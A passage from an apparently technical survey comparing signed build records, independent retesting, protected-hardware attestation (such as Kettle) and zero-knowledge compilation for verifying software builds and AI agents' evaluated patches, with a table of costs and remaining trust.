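### Kettle and other work from 2026

Kettle, which Arko and Asad developed at the company Confidential.ai, is a later system of this kind for AMD and Intel processors. It writes its record in SLSA's format and has the hardware sign the record's digest, so existing tools can read it. A verifier makes three checks:

- The hardware's signature is genuine, and the measurement of the machine is on a list of accepted ones.
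- The record's digest matches the one that the hardware signed.
- The program's digest matches the one in the record.

Somebody has to decide which measurements belong on the list. Hugenroth and colleagues recommended a reproducible build for the first machine image but left that for later. Arko and Asad publish an image that anyone can rebuild to find out what its measurement should be. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026), a study of 115 systems that use protected hardware, argues that this step is essential because a signed measurement is useful only if somebody can trace it back to source code. So protected hardware still depends on reproducible builds, but for one image instead of every program.

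The list also has the same weakness as the customer's expected workflow digest. An administrator who can add a measurement to the list can have any machine accepted.

Arko and Asad say that a project's build steps cannot interfere with the record, but Kettle assembles the record inside the machine where those steps run, and they list a sandbox to protect it as future work. This may be acceptable for a company that builds its own trusted code, but it would be a serious gap in a system that tests agents' patches. They also exclude physical attacks by whoever has the machine, which is reasonable when a cloud provider runs it. If an evaluator kept the protected machines in its own office, outsiders would have to trust the people the system is supposed to check.

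*Attestable Audit* (2026) adapts the idea to private source code. Its certificate contains digests of the source and build settings and a measurement of the finished program, but none of the files. The makers of a private benchmark could use a similar certificate to prove that two agents faced the same hidden tests. Readers would still have to trust someone who had seen the tests to judge their quality.

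### Cost and remaining trust

| | Signed record | Independent rebuilding or retesting | Protected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work to set up | A few lines in the workflow, and a list of expected digests | Years for some large builds, little for a saved patch | A few lines in the workflow, and a service that runs protected machines |
| Cost of each run | Small | Another full build or test run for each party | In the 2025 prototype, 42 seconds plus 14% to 62% more time |
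| Whom users still have to trust | The CI provider, and whoever controls the expected digests | At least one of the parties | The hardware manufacturer, and whoever controls the accepted measurements |
| Would it have exposed the SolarWinds change? | Probably not, if the compromised server wrote the record | Yes, with a clean machine and a reproducible build | Probably, if somebody had checked the measurement |
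| Does it expose the administrator's new workflow? | Only if the verifier expects the old digest | Yes, if the tester uses another workflow | Only if the verifier expects the old digest |

All three leave malicious source code, weak tests and bad shared inputs undetected.

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores a fourth approach, in which whoever compiles a program also produces a mathematical proof that a particular compiler made it from particular source code. Others can check the proof without repeating the build or trusting a hardware manufacturer. These proofs take a lot of computation, so they are unlikely to become routine for test runs soon.

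For an agent's patch, retesting is usually the best place to start because it takes few resources, needs no special hardware, and does not depend on the first evaluator's workflow. Evaluators can make retesting possible by saving every patch, including those that failed, with the image and tests. A signed record of what the evaluator claimed at the time also helps, because it prevents anyone from replacing a patch or a test list unnoticed before the retest.

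Protected hardware makes more sense if the tests or the code must stay secret, since outsiders then cannot repeat the work. A company that only wants to check its own agent on public code would probably gain more from giving the patches and a clean machine to a colleague outside the administrator's team.
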